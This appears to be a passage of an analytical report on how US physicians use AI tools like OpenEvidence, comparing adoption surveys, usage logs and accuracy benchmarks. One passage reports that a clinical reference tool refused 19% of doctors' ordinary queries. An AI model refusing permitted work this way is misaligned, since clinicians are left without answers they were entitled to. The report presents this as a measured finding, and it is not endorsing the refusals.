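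In *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, the AMA described the first rise, from 38% to 66%, as a 78% jump, though those rounded figures give 74%. The share of doctors who named a use had grown by only about 26%.

Even the 10-point rise is in doubt, because the AMA introduced the "uncertain" answer in 2024. In 2023, doctors who weren't sure had to name a use or say they had none. If some of them guessed that they used AI, the 2023 figure of 38% was too high by later standards, and the true rise by 2024 was larger than 10 points.

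The longer list could also have raised the 2026 figure. The AMA listed 15 uses in the earlier waves and 17 in 2026, when it added patient-facing clinical chatbots and virtual patient simulations for training. A new item raises the adoption rate only if some doctors use it and nothing else on the list. Few doctors are likely to use patient simulations and no other AI, so this effect is probably small.

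### Who answered

The AMA did not say in its 2026 report how it recruited physicians or how many it invited. For the 2024 wave, it drew its sample from its Physician Professional Data file, a database of US doctors that includes those who are not AMA members, and ran the survey through the survey company Qualtrics. If it did the same in 2026, it started from a better list than Doximity's membership. Doctors interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply.

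Half of the respondents had been in practice for at least 20 years after training, so a surplus of young doctors is unlikely to explain the high figure. The mix of workplaces may matter more. In the AMA's *Ready for health AI?*, which covers the earlier wave, the figure was 72% among employed physicians and 64% among those in private practice.

Of the 1,692 physicians, 1,342 answered the question about AI use, and 72% of those named a use. Among all 1,692, the share would be 57% if none of the other 350 used AI and 78% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but doctors with little interest in AI may be more likely to abandon a survey about it, which would make 72% somewhat too high.

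The AMA also changed how it handled unfinished surveys. It excluded them in 2023 and 2024 but included some in 2026. If less interested doctors tend to stop early, the old rule would have removed more of them, and the true rise since 2024 would be slightly larger than the published one.

### What the doctors use AI for

Summarizing medical research has become the most common use on the AMA's list. Its share rose from 6% in 2023 to 13% in 2024, and then tripled.

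| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The 17% figure for diagnosis may understate how many doctors let AI influence their clinical decisions. A doctor who asks a clinical reference tool how to treat a patient's pneumonia would probably choose the category for research and standards of care. The AMA's categories therefore don't clearly separate literature searches from clinical decisions, and neither do the reported results of the November survey.

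The average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026, almost entirely because more doctors used AI. The AMA presents the rise as doctors using AI for a broader range of things, but the average includes doctors who use no AI. It must include them, because the seven uses in the table alone add up to about 2.5 for each doctor who named any, which is more than 2.3. Dividing by the share of doctors who named a use gives about 2.9 uses per AI user in 2023 (1.1 ÷ 0.38) and 3.2 in 2026 (2.3 ÷ 0.72). The two extra items on the list may account for part of that small increase.

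The AMA also asked doctors what they expected to use by the end of 2026. Among those who considered research summaries relevant to their practice, 70% said they already used AI for them or would by then. Similar forecasts have been too high before. In the 2024 survey, 57% said they used AI for translation or planned to within a year, but by early 2026 only 18% did. The AMA may have asked the 2024 question only of doctors who considered translation relevant, which would explain some of the 39-point gap, but probably not all of it.

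None of these figures is a daily-use rate. The AMA did find that 35% of physicians use AI daily, but that question was about personal use outside work, including customer service chatbots and AI-assisted web searches, so this figure can't be compared with Doximity's daily-use rate.

### Why the AMA found 81% and Doximity 63%

Without the uncertain doctors, the comparison is between 72% and 63%. Timing may explain part of the remaining nine-point gap. If the answers to Doximity's winter wave came in evenly, the AMA's came about six weeks later on average. Adoption in Doximity's surveys had been growing by about two points a month, so the delay might account for three points of the gap.

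The form of the question probably explains much of the remaining difference. Doximity asked, "Are You Currently Using AI in Your Practice?" To answer yes, a doctor had to think of something they do and regard it as AI. The AMA gave doctors a list of AI uses to choose from. A doctor whose clinic uses AI to translate discharge instructions might think only of ChatGPT and answer no to Doximity, but tick "translation services" on the AMA's list.

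The list also includes some uses of AI that a doctor might never deal with personally. The AMA's earlier list included customer service chatbots, automated insurance pre-authorization and predictions of staffing needs. Ramnanan, a physician, told the AMA that her group uses AI for scheduling, billing and processing faxes. A doctor in a group like hers could reasonably tell the AMA that their practice incorporates AI, even if only the office staff use it. eMarketer, in *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* (2026), took the 81% to be the share of doctors who say their healthcare organization uses AI in some capacity.

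The two surveys agree much more closely on particular tasks. In Doximity's winter wave, 35% of physicians used AI for literature search, while 39% in the AMA's survey used it for summaries of research and standards of care. Similarly, 29% in Doximity's survey used AI scribes and similar voice tools, and 28% in the AMA's used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. The categories don't match exactly, but if the AMA had reached a much more enthusiastic group of doctors, its figures for these common tasks should have been well above Doximity's. The wording of the general question is therefore a better explanation for the difference in overall adoption than the sample of doctors surveyed.

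The surveys also covered different mixes of specialties, which may have narrowed the gap. About 13% of the AMA's respondents were surgeons, who tend to use AI less and were scarce in Doximity's sample. Leaving them out would probably have raised the AMA's figure. Another fifth worked in hospital-based specialties. These usually include radiology, where software that reads images is well established, so including them could have raised the figure.

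Both 63% and 72% are defensible estimates of the share of doctors who knowingly used AI in their work at the start of 2026, but the 81% figure measures something different.

### Two smaller surveys

Elation Health, which sells electronic record software with AI features to primary care practices, surveyed its own users in September and October 2026. *Elation Health Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 75% of the clinicians used AI daily, up from 45% in May 2025.

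Elation's 75% figure for daily use is a share of the clinicians who used AI. The survey received 218 responses, 163 from clinicians and the rest from administrative and billing staff, but its main analysis covers only the 142 people who used AI, including 120 clinicians. Seventy-five percent of those 120 is 90, so if none of the other 43 clinicians used AI daily, the rate among all 163 would be 55%. It could be higher, since some of the 43 may have used AI but not finished the survey.

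Among AI users, Elation's 75% is almost the same as the 74% in Doximity's winter wave. It is lower than the 88% Doximity found among family doctors who use AI, but Elation's sample had only 120 clinicians, so its margin of error is about eight points.

The rise from 45% is less reliable. Elation had widened the survey to cover more categories of AI by 2026, so doctors had more ways to qualify as daily users. The 45% figure is also unclear. Elation's *Nearly 40% of Primary Care Clinicians Now Use AI Daily* gives a rate of 39.3% from a 2025 survey of 291 customers. If that was the May survey, Elation has since raised the figure to 45%, perhaps by leaving out respondents who don't use AI.

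The headline on Pennic's article, that 75% "Use AI Daily and See It as Necessary for Practice Sustainability", combines two separate results. Three-quarters of clinicians use AI daily, and three-quarters think it will probably or definitely become necessary for primary care practices. The share who gave both answers could be as low as 50%.

Offcall's October 2025 poll, which put daily use at 67%, had a sample even more likely to overrepresent AI users. Offcall asked its newsletter readers to take the survey and pass it on, and promised a "thank you" prize to those who did both. Doctors interested in AI had more reason to respond and to send the survey to like-minded colleagues. Only 3% of the 1,000 respondents said they never use AI.

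Another 2025 survey, by the healthcare data company HealthLink Dimensions, found that 41% of physicians used no AI tools, according to Medical Economics' *How physicians are really using AI in 2025* (2025). A few months of growth can't explain the difference between 3% and 41%, even though adoption was rising quickly that year.

Offcall's questionnaire, *What Doctors Really Feel About AI in Medicine* (2025), asked which company or tool "made the biggest difference" in a doctor's practice. OpenEvidence got 45% and ChatGPT 16%. Fierce Healthcare presented the results as a ranking of the tools physicians use most, but a doctor might use ChatGPT every evening for letters and still name OpenEvidence because it once helped with a difficult case. AI built into the record system may also score low on such a question, since doctors may not think of it as a separate tool. Epic's AI got 1.8%, the same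 as Doximity.

Doctors could name more than one tool, so the 45% may not be a share of doctors. *OpenEvidence Assessment*, an online review of the product, gives the figure as a share of all the tool use that doctors reported. If that is right, more than 45% of doctors could have named OpenEvidence. Either way, OpenEvidence had a large lead among Offcall's respondents. HealthLink Dimensions found ChatGPT in first place, with far fewer doctors using specialist products, so the order may depend heavily on which doctors are surveyed and which products they are asked about.

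The table sets these results beside Doximity's.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | Jan–Feb 2026 | 1,342 physicians who answered | Which of 17 AI uses are in your practice? | 72% named a use; 81% with "uncertain" |
| Doximity, winter wave | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | About 1,400 members in 15 specialties | Are you using AI in your practice? | 63% |
| Doximity, compensation report | June 2026 | Physicians; number unpublished | How often do you use AI for clinical or administrative work? | 66% daily or weekly |
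| Elation Health | Sept–Oct 2026 | 120 clinicians who use AI, all Elation users | How often do you use AI? | 75% daily |
| Offcall | Oct 2025 | 1,000 physicians, recruited partly by newsletter | How much do you use AI in clinical practice? | 67% daily |
| Offcall | Oct 2025 | Same | Which tool made the biggest difference? | OpenEvidence 45%, ChatGPT 16% |
| HealthLink Dimensions | 2025 | Physicians | Do you use any AI tools? | 41% use none |

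## What 271 million queries to OpenEvidence show

More than half a million US physicians asked OpenEvidence questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to the company's usage logs. The average physician using it asked about 37 questions a month, or fewer than two per working day. The figures come from *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, by Patel, Finlayson and colleagues, which the AMA's journal JAMA published on 15 October 2026. Unlike the surveys, the study doesn't depend on which doctors chose to reply or how well they remembered their habits.

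### How the study worked

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston led the work, which covered 952,008 clinicians and about 271 million queries. Yesil (2026) reports in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* that 556,200 of the clinicians, or 58%, were physicians. The other 396,000 or so were nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also diagnose patients and prescribe drugs.

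All of the users had verified accounts. Clinicians can sign up for OpenEvidence with their National Provider Identifier, according to UMass Chan Medical School. The US government issues these numbers and lists each holder's profession and specialty in a public register. The researchers may have used that register to sort users into groups, though their exact method is unconfirmed. Verification establishes who owns an account, but a resident could still use a supervisor's login.

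Patel and colleagues used a large language model to sort queries by clinical purpose and topic. A question about which blood thinner is safest in advanced kidney disease, for example, might have "treatment" as its purpose and "kidney disease" as its topic. Researchers usually check such sorting by having doctors label a sample by hand and measuring how often the model agrees. It is unconfirmed whether Patel and colleagues did this, how well the model performed, or whether it sorted every query.

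Sorting errors would distort the smaller categories most. The study put 13.9% of queries under diagnosis. If the model had wrongly put 5% of all other queries there, the true share would be about 9%. The same mistake with treatment would lower its share only from 33% to 30%, and treatment would still be well ahead.

### Who paid for it and who took part

Harvard Medical School describes the study as federally funded, but the funding agency is unconfirmed. Three of the authors came from OpenEvidence, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The journal is also tied to the company through the JAMA Network's content agreement with OpenEvidence.

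OpenEvidence benefits from findings that many clinicians use its product, because it sells ads that are shown to them. The company told the Miami Herald that physicians see ads on 5% of their questions, which would be about two a month for the average user. Many of the advertisers are drug companies, which want to reach doctors who are choosing a treatment.

Outside researchers can't repeat the count unless OpenEvidence gives them its logs. But some of the study's results suggest that OpenEvidence's own claims are too high, so the study doesn't seem designed to inflate the company's numbers.

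### How use grew

Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average number of queries per user rose from 18.0 a month to 39.5. Multiplying the two gives roughly 6,400 queries in the first month and 28 million in the last.

The growth looks so steep because hardly anyone used OpenEvidence at the start. The 2,000-fold increase is for one product, and doctors' overall use of AI can't have grown nearly that much.

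Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, contrasted this with electronic health records, which doctors adopted slowly until the government stepped in. The comparison is a little unfair, because a hospital has to buy a record system, install it and train its staff, whereas a doctor can download OpenEvidence free and start using it the same day, with or without the employer's knowledge.

Most users seem to have kept using OpenEvidence. About 74% of the clinicians in the study (703,265 out of 952,008) were active in the study's final month. The Swiss doctor Jean Gabriel Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?*, reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next. That figure doesn't establish his conclusion that AI has become an everyday working tool, because a doctor who asks one question in May and another in June also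 counts as returning.

### Fewer than two queries per working day

Physicians averaged 37.1 queries a month, according to Yesil, or about 1.8 a day in a month with 21 working days. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5, or about 2.1 a day.

The median physician in the AMA's survey spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care, or about 150 hours a month. A physician with those hours and an average number of queries would consult OpenEvidence about once every four hours of patient care. If the study counted follow-up questions separately, the queries could involve even fewer patients, since a doctor might ask three things about one difficult case.

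Only about half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. If that share holds for the average physician, it comes to 19 such questions a month, a little under one per working day.

None of this shows how many physicians use OpenEvidence every day. If 100 physicians ask 3,700 questions in a month, they average 37 each. They might each ask 37, spread evenly over the month, which would make all 100 daily users. But the average would be about the same if 20 of them asked 150 each, about seven per working day, and the other 80 asked about nine each, roughly two a week. Only those 20 would then be daily users.

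Use of most online products is lopsided in this way, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. Someone with access to the logs could settle the question by counting the working days on which each physician asked at least one question, then publishing the share of physicians who did so on all or nearly all of their working days.

### The company's claims and the surveys

The logs do make it possible to test some of OpenEvidence's claims about its reach. In NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* (May 2026), company representatives said that roughly 650,000 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the total, actively use the product. The study found 556,200 physicians over the whole 30 months, about 94,000 fewer, even though it included any who tried the product only once. OpenEvidence may count doctors whom the researchers couldn't verify, or define "doctor" more broadly.

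The claims about daily use are harder to believe. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily, O'Reilly reported. The company's figures imply a total of about a million US doctors, so 40% would be 400,000 people. If physicians made up 58% of active users in June 2026, the same share as in the whole study group, about 411,000 physicians used OpenEvidence at least once that month. For the 40% estimate to be right, nearly all of them would have had to use it on an average day. Even if two-thirds of active users were physicians, 85% of those physicians would have had to use it on an average day.

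MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* goes further and claims that a majority of practising US physicians use OpenEvidence daily. That would be more than 500,000 physicians a day, which is more than the estimated number who used it in a month. The article's other claim, of a million consultations in one day, is quite plausible because the 28 million queries in June average over 900,000 a day, and presumably more on weekdays.

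The surveys' adoption figures look reasonable beside OpenEvidence's logs. If there are about a million US physicians, 56% of them used OpenEvidence at least once in two and a half years. Doximity's winter adoption rate for AI of every kind was 63%, and 72% of doctors in the AMA's survey named a particular use, though the AMA's headline figure was 81%. In the logs, about 41% of physicians used OpenEvidence in June. That is close to the 39% who told the AMA that they use AI to summarize research and standards of care, although the two figures measure different things.

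Doximity's finding that more than half of physicians use AI daily could be right even if far fewer use OpenEvidence daily, because OpenEvidence's logs don't cover AI scribes or ChatGPT. eMarketer's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* describes a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, in which 83% used ChatGPT.

### What clinicians ask

Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of all queries and diagnosis 13.9%, so clinicians asked more than twice as often about what to do for a patient as about what the patient had. (Harvard gives the 13.9% as a share of all queries, while Nonalgorithmic describes both categories as shares of physicians' questions. With physicians a majority of the users, the difference is probably small.)

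Queries about treatment probably outnumber those about diagnosis simply because most appointments are with people who have already been diagnosed. A patient with diabetes, for example, is diagnosed once and then needs decisions about drugs, doses and side effects for decades.

Yesil takes the results to mean that clinicians rely on AI for complex treatment decisions, but the categories don't measure complexity. Checking the usual dose of amoxicillin for a child and choosing third-line chemotherapy would both count as treatment questions.

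Of the queries, 48.1% were about something other than a clinical decision. The breakdown of these is unconfirmed, but some were probably paperwork and some exam study, since OpenEvidence can also write discharge notes and make study materials for medical exams, according to NBC News. Clinical decisions made up only a narrow majority of queries even in a product built to answer medical questions, which matters for the claim that doctors have moved from administrative uses of AI to clinical ones.

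That majority may be shrinking. In May, Jena told NBC News that 60% of searches were about clinical decisions, based on 90 million queries the team was then examining. If those were the earliest 90 million of the 271 million, the share among the rest would be about 48%. But the team may have drawn the 90 million from the whole period, or changed its categories before publication, in which case the difference would not indicate a decline.

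### Who uses it most

The study compared each group's share of OpenEvidence use with its share of the physician workforce. A ratio of 2 means that a group's share of use is twice its share of the workforce.

| Group of physicians | Use ratio |
|---|---|
| Within ten years of graduation | 2.54 |
| Residents and fellows | 1.84 |
| Oncology and hematology | 2.00 |
| Internal medicine | 1.88 |
| Family medicine | 1.80 |
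| Radiology | 0.24 |
| Orthopedics | 0.24 |
| Ophthalmology | 0.23 |

The 2.54 ratio for recent graduates probably counts queries rather than people, though this is unconfirmed. If 56% of all physicians have used OpenEvidence, a group in which every doctor had used it would have a ratio of people of only about 1.8 (100 ÷ 56), well below 2.54. If the ratio does count queries, recent graduates who use the tool must ask, on average, at least 40% more questions than the average physician who uses it.

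This would also explain why the age gap looks much wider here than in Doximity's March report, where physicians in their fifties were almost as likely to use AI as those in their thirties. A survey of whether doctors use AI counts a 35-year-old who consults it ten times a day the same as a 55-year-old who tried it last month, while the logs reflect how often each of them uses it.

The physicians in the top group have presumably finished their training, since residents and fellows have their own row. Recent graduates who practise alone no longer have a supervisor to ask, which might be one reason they query OpenEvidence more than trainees do, though the ratios alone aren't enough to establish that.

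Use varies widely by specialty. Relative to their numbers, oncologists and hematologists used OpenEvidence almost nine times as much as ophthalmologists. Cancer drugs and guidelines change quickly, and internists and family doctors see a wide range of conditions, so these doctors all have a lot to look up. Orthopedic surgeons are less likely to find written answers to their hardest problems.

A specialty with a low ratio may still use other kinds of AI. Radiologists, for example, have used software that analyzes scans for years, and that work doesn't involve a chatbot that answers questions about the literature. But the ratios reinforce the concern that Doximity's March sample, with so few surgeons, overstated how much the whole profession uses AI for literature search.

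### Questions outside the doctor's specialty

The share of queries on topics outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Jena called this one of the study's two main findings and said physicians often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

That reading is too strong for emergency physicians. Their specialty is defined by where and when they treat people, and its subject matter overlaps with nearly every other field. In an ordinary shift, an emergency physician might ask about a heart attack, a broken wrist and an overdose, which also fall under cardiology, orthopedics and toxicology. If the model classified each question by organ or disease, most of an emergency department's daily work would count as outside emergency medicine.

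The oncologists' 35% is lower but may be more worrying. An oncologist treating a woman who has both breast cancer and heart failure might ask whether to change her heart medication, which is outside the oncologist's training. Some of the 35% will be less clear-cut. For example, a model could classify a question about bowel inflammation caused by a cancer drug as gastroenterology, even though oncologists regularly deal with this side effect.

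Quick answers help doctors most with questions outside their field, but those are also the questions where doctors are least equipped to notice a bad answer. Nonalgorithmic and Jeannot both make this point, and Jeannot connects it to automation bias. How much it matters depends on what the doctor would have done otherwise. An oncologist who asks OpenEvidence instead of phoning a cardiologist has lost the patient a specialist's opinion, but if the oncologist used to guess, or to leave the heart drugs alone, the patient may well be better off. The logs record the question but not whether the doctor called a specialist.

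### After the answer appears

The study also doesn't show what doctors did with the answers. A doctor who asks which antibiotic to give a patient with a penicillin allergy might follow the advice, reject it, or want reassurance about a prescription already written, and the query would be the same in each case.

We could learn a little more from the logs if they record whether doctors open the papers that an answer cites. A very low rate would suggest that few doctors check, but a high rate would be harder to interpret, because a doctor can open a paper without finding the relevant passage, and a doctor who already knows the paper doesn't need to open it.

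Learning what happened to patients would take a different kind of study. Researchers could link queries to medical records and see whether prescriptions changed afterwards. But doctors tend to look things up when a case is difficult, so patients whose doctors used the tool might do worse even if every answer was excellent. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by introducing the tool to clinics in random order and comparing patients at clinics that have it with patients at clinics still waiting for it.

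Patel and colleagues didn't assess whether the answers were correct, either. Treatment is the largest clinical category in the logs, but Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of these tools have tested them on diagnosis and exam-style questions.

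## How accurate the tools' answers are

Three in four doctors in the November survey had caught errors in AI output, according to Yesil. That share depends on how often AI is wrong, how much doctors use it and how many of its errors they notice.

Based on OpenEvidence's logs, the average physician makes about 37 queries a month, or roughly 445 a year. If 1% of the answers contained an error and doctors noticed 30% of the errors, a doctor would notice an error in 0.3% of answers (0.01 × 0.30). The chance of noticing none in a year would be 0.997^445, or about 26%, so about 74% of doctors would notice at least one.

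If 3% of answers were wrong and doctors noticed only 10% of the errors, they would again notice an error in 0.3% of answers, and the survey results would be the same.

| Answers with an error | Errors noticed | Caught per doctor per year | Missed per doctor per year | Doctors who catch at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 1.3 | 3.1 | 74% |
| 3% | 10% | 1.3 | 12.0 | 74% |

The survey figure therefore fixes neither the error rate nor the number of errors that doctors miss.

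Both rows assume, unrealistically, that every doctor asks the same number of questions and that one error doesn't make another more likely. If a fifth of doctors asked 150 questions a month and the rest asked nine, only about 42% would catch an error in a year. For 75% to catch one, doctors would have to notice errors in about 1.1% of answers, nearly four times as many. Errors also cluster, because a tool that relies on an outdated guideline may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. And the survey may have let doctors count errors from any year and any kind of AI, including scribes. Over two years instead of one, the 74% in the table would become 93%.

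The share of errors that doctors notice probably varies with the question. epocrates, which publishes a drug reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians and reported in April 2026 that three in four worried about accuracy. It pointed out that a doctor can check an answer about one guideline fairly easily, but a summary of a large body of research is much harder to verify, especially in an unfamiliar field.

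Measuring the error rate requires checking the answers that looked fine as well as the ones that looked wrong. Researchers have done this in several ways, and "accurate" means something different in each. A model may pick the right antibiotic from five options in an exam but give a bad answer to a doctor who forgets to mention the patient's allergy. Even a good answer doesn't improve the decision if the doctor was already going to prescribe that drug. And if the infection is viral, an antibiotic won't speed the patient's recovery.

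### Exam questions and doctors' own questions

General-purpose models beat two clinical reference tools on every test in a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 against UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence.

The systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from a collection called MedQA, and 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians. They also answered 100 queries that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own version of GPT during their work. Twelve US physicians rated the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer without knowing which system had produced it. The researchers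 added Google's AI Overview to this test because doctors see it when they search the web.

Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise, gives the scores.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
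| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The exam results are less one-sided than "every test" suggests. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, or 0.6 percentage points. Gemini beat it by 39 questions, far too many to be due to chance. The gaps on HealthBench are wider, but OpenAI created that benchmark and its own model came first.

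The doctors' own queries are the best evidence of the three. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), two researchers who did not take part in the study, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at an education and research center, and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, both said they found this part the most compelling. The general-purpose models led by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The systems did not differ significantly on safety alone, although reviewers often criticized OpenEvidence and Google in written comments for omissions that could affect safety.

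UpToDate's low score may partly reflect caution, since it refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%. How the reviewers scored refusals is unconfirmed, but if they gave every refusal the lowest score, the answers UpToDate did provide would average about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. A refusal doesn't help the doctor, but it is unlikely to lead to a wrong prescription.

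### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its main scientific objection was possible contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and general-purpose models may have been trained on their questions and answers. The journal's peer reviewers had raised a similar concern, and Oermann's team added the 100 hospital queries in response. The general-purpose models also did better on those queries, so contamination can't explain the whole result.

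UpToDate reasonably complained that the sample was small, that outsiders could not reproduce the test, and that the test lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers. The researchers released their scoring rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions. A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer may also reward a wrong one that reads well. Ghassemi expected this kind of rating to favor the general-purpose models because they are more fluent.

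OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the authors' request for access to its software to power their own medical AI. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the institution required. The allegation is relevant to the paper's advice because the authors suggest that hospitals develop their own models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. A conflict seems unlikely to have swayed the twelve reviewers, who didn't know which system they were rating, but it could have influenced the choice of queries.

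A later preprint had the opposite result. In it, 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. On each of five measures, including accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general-purpose models, with wins exceeding losses by 25 to 39 percentage points. No author worked for OpenEvidence, but Spichak reports that the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

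The two studies may have reached different results partly because they used different questions. GPT and its rivals did best in the study by Oermann's team, which used questions doctors had typed into a GPT model, while OpenEvidence did best in the preprint on questions doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. Doctors may already be sending each tool the questions it handles well. Rodman does this deliberately, looking up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but taking a tricky case to a general-purpose model. The source of the questions can't fully explain the results, though, because OpenEvidence also came out ahead on the preprint's 187 HealthBench questions.

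The models in the *Nature Medicine* comparison are also no longer the newest. By July 2026, researchers were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on medical cases (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*). The reference tools keep changing too, so the scores are a poor guide to which product is better now.

### Doximity's own tests

Doximity's products have come out ahead in the company's own comparisons. In *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians put their own questions to DoxGPT, Doximity's assistant, and to a rival such as OpenEvidence or ChatGPT, then compared the answers. In 1,315 comparisons from late 2025, doctors who expressed a preference chose DoxGPT more than twice as often as the rival. But in 67% of the comparisons they rated the preferred answer as "Nearly the same" or a "Bit better", so the choice between these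 products may matter little for most questions.

Doximity's dose-verification tool also beat general-purpose models in the company's October research. Hughes reported Doximity's claim that those models made many dosing errors, some dangerous. Key details are unconfirmed: which models Doximity tested, how many cases it used and where they came from, how often each system was wrong, and what counted as "dangerous".

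The definition of "dangerous" could change the result a great deal. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. But if a model suggests 650 mg of acetaminophen when the reference answer is 1,000 mg, most adults would come to no harm. A study that counted both as errors could report a high error rate even if nearly all the errors were like the acetaminophen one.

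The choice of cases matters as much. If Doximity picked doses that models were known to get wrong, the error rate would be a poor guide to how often they get the doses doctors usually look up wrong. Doximity also compared a product built for one task with general-purpose models. A hospital would learn more from a comparison with the dose checks already in its record system, or with a pharmacist. General-purpose models may well make dangerous dosing errors, but without the missing details, Doximity's research is weak evidence of how often.

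### Advice on whole cases

A doctor who asks for a dose needs one number. A doctor who asks how to manage a patient needs a plan, which can fail because of what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* tests plans of this kind. Its researchers, mainly at Stanford and Harvard, started from real requests that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They altered details to protect patients' privacy and settled on 100 cases in ten specialties. They also made ten variants of each, changing details that should not affect the advice. (Lazarus describes the total as 1,100 real cases, but 1,000 of them are variants.)

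In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the dose, talk to her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Both answers are fluent and detailed, and a hurried doctor could accept either.

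For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. A tool made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action and an error of omission if it left out a necessary one. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians called it severe.

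Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of harmful errors of all severities, according to Lazarus.

The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a tool's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the tool included, with greater weight on actions that could prevent or cause severe harm. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A tool with 90% precision and 50% recall would score 64%, below the simple average of 70%, so high precision can't fully make up for leaving out appropriate actions. Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision.

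This makes the 3% row in the table at the start of this section look more plausible than the 1% row. If most errors are omissions, the hardest kind to catch, doctors probably notice only a small share of them.

The error rates don't measure how often patients would be harmed. The grading software was strict, and often counted an action as missing if the tool had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, such as telling a patient when to come back, which most doctors would do without a reminder. The cases were also hard enough that a primary care doctor had sent them to a specialist.

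Clinical reference tools did best here, the reverse of the *Nature Medicine* result. As a group, the four reference tools in the automated tests beat the four leading general-purpose models, however the researchers worded the request. The two studies may disagree because they set different tasks. Makers of reference tools can instruct their software to cover tests, treatment and follow-up routinely, and answers that do so score better on *First, do NOHARM*. When the researchers asked for a complete plan, the general-purpose models improved, while the reference tools got slightly worse, probably because they already had similar instructions. A hospital therefore can't assume that either kind of product is more accurate for every purpose.

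### Two companies in first place

*Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026), by Doximity's head of medical AI, announced the company's success. Less than two weeks later, AMBOSS (2026), which sells a rival reference tool, announced that its product was the most accurate and complete clinical AI in the benchmark, ahead of Doximity's.

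The companies may have used different measures or different versions of the results. But in the automated tests, the researchers found no statistically significant differences in severe error rates among the four reference tools, so the order among them means little. The researchers also typed the 100 basic cases by hand into a range of products. Products they tested both ways scored lower by hand, so a ranking that mixes the two methods would be unfair.

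One company asked for a second attempt because it had been updating its system during the first, and the researchers published both results. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, disputed Doximity's score, telling Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow retests for "AIs with perfect memories". A product that had stored the cases could do better the second time. The researchers checked whether systems had memorized the public cases and found no sign of it, but that check might not detect a company that had kept the private ones.

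### Whether doctors decide better with AI

The strongest recent evidence on decisions comes from a randomized study in the same paper. The researchers had 101 fully qualified US physicians in general fields such as family medicine each write plans for six cases. The doctors could use web search and reference works but no AI for two cases, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. This let the researchers compare each doctor's plans across the three conditions.

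The doctors wrote 606 plans, 202 under each condition. Plans scored significantly higher under the two conditions that allowed AI than under the one that didn't, though the researchers called the gains modest. Doctors using AI scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone.

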